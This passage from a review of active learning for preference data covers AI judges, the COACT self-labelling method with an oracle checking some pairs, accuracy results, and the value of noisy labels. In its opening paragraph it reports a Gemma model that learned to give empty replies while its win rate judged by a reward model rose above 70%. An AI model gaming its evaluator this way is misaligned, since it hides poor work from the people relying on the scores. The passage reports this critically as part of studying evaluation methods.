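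These judges were reward models and GPT-5 models, not people, and they named a winner for every pair. In one run with the safety reward model, Gemma learned to return an empty reply to all 16 prompts checked, while its measured win rate rose above 70%. A human annotator would surely have rejected the empty replies. Because every question gets an answer with the same effort, the experiment also can't show whether active selection wastes people's time on pairs they can't compare. It tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so a method that predicts which pairs people can answer might still beat random selection.

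### Dividing the labels between people and AI

Active learning normally leaves every case that the learner doesn't ask about unlabelled. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, have the model label many of those cases itself. The method, tested on mathematics and physics problems, works in rounds:

1. The model answers each question eight times. An attempt with the most common answer becomes the preferred response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response.
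2. If the most common answer is common enough, the model provisionally keeps its own label.
3. An outside expert, called the oracle, checks 300 pairs per round. Some are the pairs on which the model agreed with itself least. The others are confident pairs whose questions look least like those that the oracle has already confirmed, judging by the model's internal activity.
4. The model uses confirmed questions as examples for writing new ones, and labels those in the same way.
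5. It trains on the oracle's labels and its own together.

Checking some confident pairs can catch confident mistakes, which uncertainty sampling and confidence filtering both miss. In the final round with a Llama 3 model, 83% to 87% of the confident labels that the method sent for checking were wrong. If it had picked the least consistent of the confident labels instead, 70% to 74% of those picked would have been wrong.

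The table shows percent accuracy after four rounds. The middle column gives the best result from three methods that choose pairs by the model's uncertainty.

| Model and test | Random selection | Best uncertainty-based method | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, grade-school mathematics | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, competition mathematics | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, physics | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
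| Qwen3 4B, grade-school mathematics | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, competition mathematics | 70.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, physics | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

Uncertainty-based selection beat random selection in five of the six rows here, which makes Oh and colleagues' result look less general. But most of CoAct's gain came from using cases that were never shown to the oracle, rather than from choosing good questions for it. Without the model's own labels and the new questions, the Llama model reached only 36.4% on grade-school mathematics, below the best uncertainty-based method.

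Xu and colleagues also give a theorem on when such extra labels help, using the exchange rate from the previous section, n × (2p − 1)². If the oracle supplies 300 perfect labels and the model adds 1,000 that are 80% correct, the extra labels are worth 360 perfect ones. A model trained only on the oracle's labels then falls short of the best possible result by at least √(1 + 360/300), or about 1.5, times as much as a model trained on both. The theorem assumes that the model's mistakes are random, but the confident errors in step 3 probably follow a pattern.

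The oracle in the main experiments was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers. Xu and colleagues got similar results when GPT-5 judged without the answers, and conclude that powerful models can replace people in this role. That may be true for problems GPT-5 can solve. But every hard question is worth asking an oracle that knows the answers, so the main experiments avoid the developer's problem of deciding which hard questions are worth asking people.

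In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study described earlier, people without help were right 71.3% of the time on the sentences that the AI was least sure of. Even if all their mistakes were random, 300 labels of that quality would be worth only about 54 perfect ones. An experiment with an oracle that is always right could therefore overstate the value of asking people about a model's hardest cases by a factor of more than five.
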